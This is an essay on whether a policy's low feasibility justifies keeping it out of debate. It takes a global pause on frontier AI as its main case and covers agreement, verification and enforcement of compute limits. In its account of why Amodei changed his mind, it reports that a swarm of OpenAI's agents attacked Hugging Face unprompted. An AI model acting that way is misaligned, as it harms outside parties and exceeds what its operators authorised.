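# Is Low Feasibility a Valid Reason to Exclude a Policy from Debate?

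## What does it mean to keep a policy out of debate because it is infeasible?

In politics, a policy's feasibility is how far a person, government or group of governments could bring it about and keep it in force. People often weigh feasibility alongside a policy's costs and benefits. Sometimes they raise it earlier to prevent that weighing, arguing that the policy's merits don't matter because it could never happen. Carelessness and overconfidence about feasibility both have a bad record. In *The feasibility issue*, the philosopher Nicholas Southwood cites the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century as a warning against ignoring institutions and human motives. He also warns that misguided ideas about feasibility can excuse the status quo and shut down debate too early.

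One current example is the proposal for a global pause on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. Campaigners have argued for some years that every state able to train such models should stop training new ones for a while. When someone says that the United States and China should negotiate a pause that binds both of them and lets each inspect the other, a common reply is that it will never happen, so there is no point discussing it.

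John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, gave a milder version of that reply in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. "We can talk about slowing down AI until we're blue in the face," he said in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, but both powers have enormous incentives to keep moving, and so the calls have little bite. Strand did not ask anyone to stop talking. Getting from "little bite" to "no point discussing it" takes an argument, and people who give the blunter reply rarely spell that argument out. In full it might run like this:

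1. A global pause would be so hard to agree, verify and enforce that it almost certainly will not happen.
2. A policy that almost certainly will not happen is infeasible.
3. It is pointless to deliberate about an infeasible policy.
4. Even if the policy has a small chance, the time that people spend debating it would do more good elsewhere.
5. People can judge the policy's chances reliably before they have debated it.
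6. Calling the policy infeasible does not itself lower its chances.
7. Whoever makes this judgment may settle the matter for everyone else.
8. Therefore everyone should leave the global pause out of debate.

The speaker says only the first and last lines aloud. Two arguments connect them. The first relies on the premises that a very unlikely policy is infeasible (2) and that deliberating about infeasible things is pointless (3). The second relies instead on the premise that time is scarce (4), so it can hold even if "unlikely" and "infeasible" mean different things. Both arguments also depend on premises 5 to 7. If premise 6 is false, for instance, the speaker is helping to create the fact he cites.

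Premise 3 has some support in ordinary practice. Southwood describes judgments of infeasibility as "deliberative agenda-setters", meaning that once people judge that they cannot do something, they stop considering whether to do it and think it odd to continue. But he is wary of this practice because the judgments are subject to systematic errors. He calls one of these errors substantive slippage, in which people dismiss a proposal because a similar one is infeasible. For example, they judge a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when they are thinking of one without higher petrol prices.

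The blogger Scott Alexander satirizes this kind of slippage in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026). A supporter proposes a pause that the United States and China would both observe, and an opponent answers every time that a unilateral American pause would hand victory to China. The supporter keeps asking whether the real worry is that China would refuse to sign, that it would sign and then cheat, that the benefits of AI are too great to delay, or that the economy would suffer, but the opponent never picks one. The opponent is a caricature, so the dialogue is poor evidence of what real opponents think, but the supporter's questions sort the possible objections well. Doubts about whether China would sign or comply are doubts about feasibility. Worries about lost benefits or economic damage concern the merits, and anyone who raises them has already joined the debate. *AI pause will likely backfire*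 also raises an objection on the merits when it argues that AI safety research may not flourish while work on capabilities is on hold.

Calling a policy infeasible is also different from calling it abhorrent. A government could exterminate every pet guinea pig in the country without much difficulty, but it should still refuse to consider it. Infeasibility also differs from the objection that discussion itself is dangerous, which is a reason to keep a workable recipe for a pathogen out of an open meeting because somebody could follow it.

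### Four senses of "debate"

The argument's conclusion is vague because "debate" covers at least four activities, and a policy can be excluded from one but remain in the others.

The narrowest kind of debate is a choice between options by a body that has to decide, such as a cabinet, a legislature or a treaty conference. Such a body excludes a policy by leaving it off the agenda. Nobody drafts the motion, the briefing paper sets out other courses, and members never vote on the pause. A body with little time has to leave out most conceivable policies, so this kind of exclusion is common and often sensible. But it matters who is choosing. Southwood imagines a journal editor who decides not to send a paper to a Professor Procrastinate because he could not feasibly finish the review in time. It would be quite different for Procrastinate to turn the paper down for that reason, even if he is right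 about himself. A small state planning its own AI policy is in roughly the editor's position, and may treat American and Chinese refusal to pause as a fact to plan around. The American government cannot so easily do that, because its own unwillingness is part of what makes a pause unlikely.

Research on options is a separate activity with a longer horizon. A policy drops out of research when funders pay for other work and ministries assign no staff to it, so no draft treaty or inspection scheme exists when somebody wants one. Researchers can also set feasibility aside on purpose. *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what a government could do to ban research aimed at systems more generally capable than humanity, and explicitly allows answers that nobody could enforce to the letter. Excluding a policy from research weakens the argument above, because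 if nobody studies how hard a pause would be to verify, premise 1 rests on impressions.

Advocates speak to change what governments are willing to do. Editors exclude a policy from advocacy by declining to print the case for it, donors by funding only more modest demands, and allies by calling it naive and asking the campaigner to drop it. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue concedes that China might not agree now, but he wants to make the offer anyway and prepare a framework that both governments could use later if a "warning shot" (an alarming event short of catastrophe) made them more willing. The objection that neither government would sign this year is weak against a plan for a later year.

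Finally, people argue about what would be right, sometimes without expecting anyone to act. Excluding a policy from this kind of debate means saying that the claim "states ought to pause" cannot be true, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Brian Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, describes this as one standard use of the concept, in which calling a proposal infeasible, in the sense of impossible, implies that no one has a moral obligation to pursue it. Many people resist the inference in particular cases. Southwood gives the example of Australia, which holds asylum-seekers in offshore processing centres. Suppose someone says that justice demands closing those centres within the week. That deadline may be infeasible, but dropping the claim for that reason seems to let Australia off too easily.

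### Four obstacles

Katja Grace, who writes for the AI Impacts blog, questions premise 1 in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). Many people believe that states and companies could hardly coordinate to stop building more dangerous AI. This sounds plausible in the abstract, but Grace asks what exactly the difficulty is. There are four possible difficulties, and people who call a pause infeasible do not always have the same one in mind.

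A policy is technically impossible if nothing anyone did would produce the result. The stopping part of a pause does not seem impossible in this sense. A company that trains models can decide to stop, and AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* grants that the leading AI startups could in theory slow their progress at any time. If any part of a pause is technically impossible, it is checking whether others have stopped.

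A policy may be infeasible because the parties it needs cannot agree. Each government might accept some version of a pause but reject every version the others would sign, or one government might refuse any pause at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, responds in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* that no country would reject a ban if it understood the threat, because it would then fear for its own survival. Agreement would then depend on persuading governments of the threat, and those that doubt it would still have reasons to refuse.

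After signing an agreement, the parties may be unable to verify that others are keeping it, or to enforce it when they find a breach. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, treats this obstacle as the one that "sinks the pause", and turns instead to controlling the most dangerous uses of AI. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* disputes a related objection, that a pause might be feasible in principle but still collapse in practice because the United States and China each desperately fear falling behind.

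Lack of political will is a different obstacle, because a government could open talks but does not want to. In September 2026, President Trump said that slowing down was out of the question because China would catch up, according to TechRadar. No negotiation on a pause had begun, so he was not describing one that had failed.

It is important to distinguish the four obstacles because evidence about one settles little about the others. An engineer may be able to say whether inspectors would notice a hidden training run in a large data centre, but that expertise doesn't help her predict the next election. Similarly, a poll that finds wide public support for a treaty is some evidence of political will, but it doesn't show whether a signatory could cheat. Someone who says "it will never happen" should therefore at least say which obstacle they mean.

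### Hard and soft constraints, and matters of degree

Obstacles also differ in how much they can change. *What do you mean by 'infeasible?'*, a student essay by Tyler Williams from the Australian National University, uses the distinction between hard and soft constraints that the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith drew in *Political Feasibility*. No change of circumstances can remove a hard constraint. Two and two cannot make five, and no parliament can ever make all carbon emissions disappear from the universe by decree. A soft constraint makes success less probable and varies with time and place. Many Americans strongly favour private gun ownership, while Australians generally feel less strongly about it, so a gun ban faces a soft constraint in both countries but a much stronger one in the United States.

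Of the four obstacles to a pause, only technical impossibility could be a hard constraint. Even so, Williams rightly counts technological limits among the soft constraints, since engineers may build an instrument that inspectors lack today. Williams also observes that people who ask whether a policy is feasible usually mean feasible now, with the people now in government, and would not call it feasible just because some future invention might make it work. A soft constraint can therefore defeat a policy this year and for many years after, but it cannot by itself justify saying "never". To say that about a pause, a speaker needs either a hard constraint or a political forecast with no end date, and the forecast is a much bolder claim.

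A second distinction, drawn by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, is between categorical and comparative tests of feasibility. A categorical, or binary, test classes a policy as either feasible or infeasible, usually according to whether it is possible. A comparative, or scalar, test treats policies as more or less feasible according to how likely they are to succeed. Philosophers dispute what exactly such tests should measure.

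Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, treated feasibility as a matter of degree in the essay that set off the exchanges of September 2026. As AP summarised it, he thought the most feasible international agreement would ban a few narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves harder still. A global pause would require more of governments than any of these, so on the same reasoning it would probably rank lower, but it would still be on the list.

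A binary judgment that a policy is impossible can exclude it from debate, but a scalar judgment that it is less likely than the others can do so only if someone sets a cut-off and justifies it. Carey observes that people compare degrees of feasibility throughout a deliberation, while choosing among options they are already considering. He adds that the comparison may not decide the choice, since the less feasible proposal sometimes leads to the better outcome.

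Abolishing the electoral college, the body of state electors that formally chooses the president, illustrates these distinctions. Abolishing it outright would take a constitutional amendment. By the usual route, two thirds of each house of Congress must propose the amendment and three quarters of the states, 38 of the 50, must ratify it. There is no technical obstacle, since the states already count the popular vote, and compliance would be easy to check. The difficulty is getting enough states to agree, because any 13 can block the change and those that expect to lose influence may be unwilling to support it. These are soft constraints. Abolition is therefore feasible on the binary test, because the Constitution lays down a procedure and Americans have completed it 27 times for other amendments. On the scalar test, its chances over the next few years are very low. Two people who agree on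 all these facts can still disagree about whether to call the amendment feasible if they are using different tests.

How people should respond to the amendment's low chance of passing depends on the kind of debate they are in. A Senate leader with a few free weeks in the calendar has a decent reason to use them for another bill. A law professor who drafts the amendment and studies its effects can ignore the Senate's calendar. A campaigner has to compare the amendment with alternatives, perhaps the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which states promise their electors to the winner of the national vote once the member states together hold a majority of electors. The compact needs no amendment and far fewer than 38 states, so it is the likelier reform, though still an uncertain one. The opposition of 13 states is not evidence for or against a citizen's claim that every vote for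 president should count equally.

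## Who has called restraint on AI infeasible, and what was answered?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months, so that safety work could catch up. No frontier company stopped. In October 2025 the institute published a shorter, more demanding statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

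In pieces written in 2026, several critics object to the 2023 letter without claiming that the companies could not have stopped. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the letter a mistake and an overreach, although he shares the worry that AI could kill everyone. The Internet Governance Project, in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause*, doubts the danger itself, since after three years of wider use humanity was still alive and unemployment was 4.3%. Because these critics wrote with hindsight, they are poor evidence of how most people argued in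 2023.

### An option to pause

Anthropic revived the subject on 4 June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and build its own successor without human help. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the report, said that AI had not reached that point and might never do so, but that it could before most institutions were ready. They thought the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Clark told CNN that his situation was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026).

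Some commentators took Anthropic's statement for a call to pause. ControlAI, which campaigns for a global limit on developing the most powerful AI, replied with an article called *Anthropic did not call for a pause*, which *Alex Amadori's Shortform* recommends. ControlAI had the better reading, because Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if other frontier labs did the same under conditions that everyone could verify, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* explains. Wanting the option to pause also differs from wanting a pause. A government could believe that no pause would work this year and still fund the inspection methods that would let it choose one later.

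Sceptics drew much of their material from the same report. Favaro and Clark wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes this passage in *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, under a heading about the AI race being unable to slow down. It describes the proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and lists the shortage of time as one of the difficulties. The obstacles here are agreement and verification, which the company that proposed the option had already named.

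### Jungpil Hahn on exit criteria and the incentive to defect

Jungpil Hahn, a professor of information systems at the National University of Singapore, wrote the most careful sceptical reply to the June report. Hahn makes two objections in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention*.

Hahn first complains that nobody has said what would end the pause. Favaro and Clark accepted that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but left all three open. Hahn asks what researchers would have to achieve in alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) before training could resume, how well they would need to understand a model's inner workings, and which institution would confirm that they did. Without answers, he argues, a pause only defers the problem.

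The lack of exit criteria would be a good objection to a pause even if every government could pause tomorrow, so the objection is not mainly about feasibility. It does affect feasibility somewhat, because a government will hesitate to sign an agreement with no stated end. The signatories of the 2025 statement did name two conditions for lifting their ban, though one of them, "broad scientific consensus", leaves much room to argue about which scientists count. The remedy for missing exit criteria is to write some, which requires discussing the pause in more detail.

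Hahn's other objection is about incentives. He quotes Anthropic's admissions that AI training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever carries on while others pause could inherit the lead. He thinks Anthropic also missed that nuclear arms control never paused physics research. Governments used treaties and mutual inspection to limit the weapons they deployed, and a balance of power gave each side a reason to comply. Those arrangements took decades to build and still have gaps. States are now much less willing to accept the burdens of verification, he says, and AI is so central to the rivalry between the United States and China that keeping a joint pause would be "strategically irrational for either party". He concludes that a pause is "structurally unlikely".

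Whether keeping a pause would be irrational depends on what each government believes it would lose by racing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a mathematical model of a race between two players, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four parameters:

- the gap in capability between the players;
- the advantage that the winner gains;
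- the cost of losing control of AI, which may be greater than the value of winning;
- uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all.

Depending on these values, the players end up in one of four situations. In "Safe Harmony" both pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" both would prefer to pause, but each fears the other will exploit its pause. In "Subversion" the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

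Hahn's claim fits Preemption. If the two governments are in that situation, better inspections alone will not produce a pause, because both want to race. In Trust, the only obstacle is each side's fear of the other, which good inspections could greatly reduce. The blog Continuations assumes something close to Trust when it argues that every lab would be better off if all slowed down together, since companies are years away from absorbing what current AI can do and the cost of racing keeps rising. That may be true of the labs, but the sceptics worry mainly about states, which want military and political advantage as well as revenue. The model cannot show which situation is real, but it does show that the sceptic's view depends on an assumption about what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe, and such beliefs can change. One of the institutions behind it also ran the 2023 campaign for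 a pause, which is a reason to examine the model's assumptions with some care.

Hahn says the call "deserves to be taken seriously" and does not ask anyone to drop the subject. He also wants governments to pay more attention to how everyday use of AI is changing the judgment of the officials who would have to govern it. When he says the pause debate "is not ours to drive", he is speaking of Singapore and its neighbours, which do not build frontier models. Like the small state planning its AI policy, they can reasonably treat the great powers' choices as given.

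### The *Free Beacon* on the nuclear treaty

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,300 employees, drawn from every American frontier AI company, signed an open letter asking the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They in effect answered the charge of infeasibility by asking for work on the obstacles. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that development might have to be paced. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, report the number of signatories in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* and recommend preparing now, with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be overblown.

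In August the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* answered the letter and two other proposals. Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis, had called in *Foreign Affairs* for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders had demanded that three companies pause, and he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were promoting a bill to ban building more AI computing power in the United States.

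The *Free Beacon* disputes Mallaby's argument by pointing to the treaty's record. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when it was ratified, and four more countries have since acquired them. Most American allies that chose not to build the bomb did so because they trusted the United States to defend them. Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and South Korea and Japan are now reconsidering for the same reason. The essay therefore credits American power, rather than the treaty, with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. It adds that Washington cannot offer comparable guarantees for AI, and that no sane leader would give up advanced cyber tools while cyberattacks are already common.

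This argument is serious because it explains both the successes and the failures of non-proliferation. But if allies gave up the bomb in return for protection, then states do accept restraint on a decisive technology when they get enough in return. The argument therefore counts against relying on a treaty text alone, and leaves open whether the United States and China could offer each other some other inducement. The *Free Beacon* says that Washington can't, but gives little support for this claim. India, Israel and Pakistan, three of the four later nuclear states, never joined the treaty. Their arsenals show that a state can refuse to sign, which is a different obstacle from cheating after signing.

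The essay's other arguments apply to narrower proposals. It reports that Chinese hackers have already used a freely downloadable model against Taiwanese government websites, and argues that an agreement to stop such tools from spreading therefore comes too late. That is a reason to doubt a ban on existing hacking tools, but it gives little reason to doubt that governments could stop the training of more capable models. The closing line, that unilateral disarmament does not work, is a fair reply to Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, whose bill would bind only the United States. Taking it as a reply to a pause that also bound China would be the mistake that Alexander satirised. The essay calls the debate inside the AI companies "a live one" and concludes that America should reject these measures and stay ahead in finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

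### September 2026: the companies and the governments

In April, Grace asked what exactly the difficulty was. She was thinking of Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Elon Musk, who all say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity and were all racing to build it. She asked whether anyone really thought a mutual pause would not happen if the four of them talked and decided they wanted one. They are rich, clever and powerful, and one of them was on a world champion team at the board game Diplomacy. She granted that they would also need the leader of China, but asked what the problem was there, and whether none of them had his phone number, he would refuse to talk, or they had nothing he wanted.

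Five months later, on 12 September, Amodei published his call to slow the pace at which companies improve their models. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. All four of Grace's people were now on record in favour of slowing down. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days before.

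It is easy to agree in public, and the companies agreed to much less than a pause. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI soon said it would too. The next step would be for competitors to agree among themselves to limit progress, which may break antitrust law. Grace does not mention this difficulty, which is why Amodei wants the government to permit such agreements. Even if all the companies had been sincere, they could not have completed the plan by themselves.

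Governments were less receptive to calls to slow AI. President Trump said on 14 September that the United States was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. He also called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy". The obstacle in his case was a lack of political will, which rested on a view about the merits of slowing down, that falling behind China would be worse than the danger from AI.

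The Chinese reaction was ambiguous. In one essay, Amodei had asked the United States to slow down and to maintain its restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called this a "Cold War playbook". KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, condemned fearmongering and confrontation but also said that all parties should work together on AI. Neither response offers or rules out a mutual limit. The Chinese side did clearly reject a slowdown on terms that would keep China behind.

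In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) agrees that China will never sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. But he argues that the United States should be prepared to threaten what he calls "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A critic might reply that such threats would harden Chinese resistance. Still, Salib treats China's agreement as dependent on the terms and the leverage, as negotiators usually do, whereas the claim that "China will never agree" doesn't specify any terms.

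The two governments did make some progress that month. Trump and Xi Jinping had a summit planned for 24 September, and the White House afterwards announced steps towards further cooperation with China and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit training runs, so the announcement shows only that the two governments will talk about AI while they compete over it, a possibility missing from some of the blunter predictions.

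### Amodei's four levels and his changing judgment

In September, Amodei ranked agreements to seek with China. AP's summary of the ranking stopped at a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he thought would be harder to agree on than a ban on the most dangerous uses or testing before release. The New Indian Express describes a fourth and highest level, a full pause, so Amodei did include a pause on his list.

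The newspaper doubts that even the speed limit is attainable. Amodei's precedent for it is SALT, the American and Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks just like one where a model is answering users' questions. The newspaper prefers the lesson of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. If the newspaper is right, the ladder may not be in the right order for every obstacle. A full pause requires more of governments than a speed limit does, but inspectors might find it easier to check that a company had stopped training than to measure how fast its models were improving themselves.

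Amodei is unusual in having judged the feasibility of restraint several times within two years. Anthropic's founding rationale already included such a judgment. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company describes its work as a bet that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports a February 2025 interview in which Amodei described an obstacle of political will. He said the arguments for danger were suggestive enough to worry him but not enough to make two rival superpowers stop, and that only a really convincing danger to civilisation would change that.

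By January 2026 Amodei sounded more fatalistic. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". According to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026), he also argued that month that slowing or stopping AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down. Eight months later he was calling for a slowdown. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Both reasons concern how dangerous AI is, and China's incentives to race had not obviously weakened since January.

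What he said in 2025 helps explain the change, since greater danger can make governments and companies more willing to act. But the change also shows how unreliable his January judgment was. He was well informed when he declared slowing down impossible, yet within the year he was proposing a version of it that his main rivals endorsed. He has so far been right that governments would resist.

His position on a full stop changed much less. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. The last two concern whether a pause is desirable, not whether it is feasible. The first is a strong reason for democracies not to stop alone, but China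 would not build powerful AI first if it kept to a mutual pause. To show that a mutual pause is infeasible, he would also need the premise that China would refuse or cheat, which he probably believes. Two months earlier he had included a full pause in his list of possible agreements, so his "infeasible" is best understood as "very unlikely".

Lifland (2026) takes up that missing premise in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply published the next day. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.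 It should resume only if China seems determined to race whatever happens, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Under this plan, the parties find out whether an agreement is feasible by trying to reach one. An American pause would use up some of the lead before they found out, and people who think the lead matters most will object to that.

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic, acting alone, adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next, and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. A leading company can evidently slow down a little while its rivals continue, but a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence about whether it could stop for years.

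### Who has asked people to stop discussing it?

The critics disagree about what the obstacle is, and several do not rely on feasibility at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) thinks an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he objects to the companies policing it. On the podcast ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, but he still prefers pacing to a pause. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a writer who publishes as Alberto guesses from the reactions of Trump and Beijing that a slowdown "ain't happening", but says he will take Amodei's intentions seriously anyway and examines the proposal.

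| Speaker | Obstacle claimed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Governance Project | None; doubts the danger | Reject a pause |
| Hahn | Agreement, verification and political will | A pause is unlikely; govern the adoption of AI as well |
| Washington Free Beacon | Agreement and enforcement | Reject a pause; stay ahead in cyber defence |
| Trump | Political will | Reject a slowdown; stay ahead of China |
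| Amodei, November 2026 | Agreement, with two objections on the merits | Prefer pacing |
| Lambert | Verification, since nobody can measure the frontier | Prefer pacing |
| Karpf | None; objects to self-regulation | Prefer regulation from outside the industry |
| Alberto | Political will | Expect failure, but discuss the proposal |

None of them asks people to stop discussing restraint. Trump comes closest, because calling a proposal a conspiracy attacks the motives of those who raise it, but even he gave a reason for rejecting it. This sample is biased, because people who think a pause is not worth considering seldom publish essays explaining why. They dismiss it more often in conversation, and in deciding what to work on, than in print.

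Amodei's November essay contains a small example of such a decision. He dismisses a pause in one sentence, then sets out five principles for legislation on frontier AI, which include a speed limit and a duty to pace development but not a full pause. He has not told anyone else to stop arguing for a pause, but legislators who worked from his outline would not get to vote on one.

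## How hard would a global pause be to agree, verify and enforce?

Training a frontier AI model takes a huge number of specialised chips, running together for months. Chips are expensive and countable, so most detailed plans for a global pause work by controlling them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turned such a plan into a draft treaty with numbers that critics can test. They work at MIRI, which favours a ban, so they have a motive to make the treaty look workable. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they concede that progress in AI could undermine it later and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

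### What the draft treaty would require

The draft measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but could do smaller ones freely. They could also keep running finished models to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips in one place, or equivalent computing power in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

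This limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could lawfully repeat that training run. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the draft with other plans and find much looser limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a design for a "Compute Pause Button", sets the ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, and two other plans set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times the draft's figure.

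A low limit is harder to enforce because smaller sites can break it, but a high limit leaves less warning before developers reach dangerous capabilities. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, points out that existing models already speed up work on their successors, so progress would be fastest just before that point. People who disagree about whether a pause is enforceable may simply have different limits in mind.

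A cap on operations would not stop AI from improving, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number needed about sevenfold on its own. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make cheating harder to catch.

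Governments would check compliance with the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, so the ban depends more than any other part of the draft on people being willing to talk. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which makes checking easier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also describes some technical checks, such as software that scans requests to AI models for signs of forbidden research, but these work only on chips that inspectors already monitor.

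### How inspectors would find and check the chips

The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to what another party does. Verifying a limit on training takes four steps.

1. Governments declare the chips on their territory, and inspectors visit data centres to count them. The research group Epoch AI, which has no powers of inspection, has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.
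2. Inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They would have few factories to watch. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. If a factory refused to take part, the coalition would try to stop its production.
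3. Inspectors check what the declared chips are doing. They can install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the work that the operator has declared. They can also slow the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can still answer users but cannot share data fast enough to train a large model together. If doubts remain, the inspectors can have the chips switched off.
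4. Intelligence agencies search for undeclared sites, using satellites, electricity records and informants.

Much of the technology for verifying a pause isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and conclude that the vast majority first need years of research and development. They remain hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the frontier companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computing use.

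Inspectors who can read engineers' work logs have less need of tamper-proof chips. But both governments would have to admit a rival's officials to some of their most valuable companies, where the officials might learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Better verification technology would reduce the need for this access, making an agreement easier to sign as well as to check. Governments have accepted similar intrusions before. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

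### Where detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as training needs fewer chips. They expect inspectors to keep control of declared chips and new production, because inspectors can monitor each chip individually and, in the worst case, shut down a data centre or halt a factory. Nobody has run such a regime, so these expectations are untested.

Satellites can usually pick out a data centre with about 10,000 H100s or more, because it needs distinctive cooling equipment and a great deal of power. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site several times larger than 10,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a plain summary of their paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more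 than roughly 10,000 H100s.

The number is uncertain because it rests on one analysis of public satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and do not model how the US and China would check each other's policing. Any of these problems could defeat a treaty before the technical limit does.

A patient developer could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with far fewer than 10,000 chips, so satellites alone could not police it, and the draft depends on the first two steps. If inspectors track every new chip, agencies need to search only once, for chips sold before the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a determined effort to trace their owners. These chips may be scattered among many small owners, but a single violator could hold as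 many as a million, an uncomfortably high limit that the census would have to reduce.

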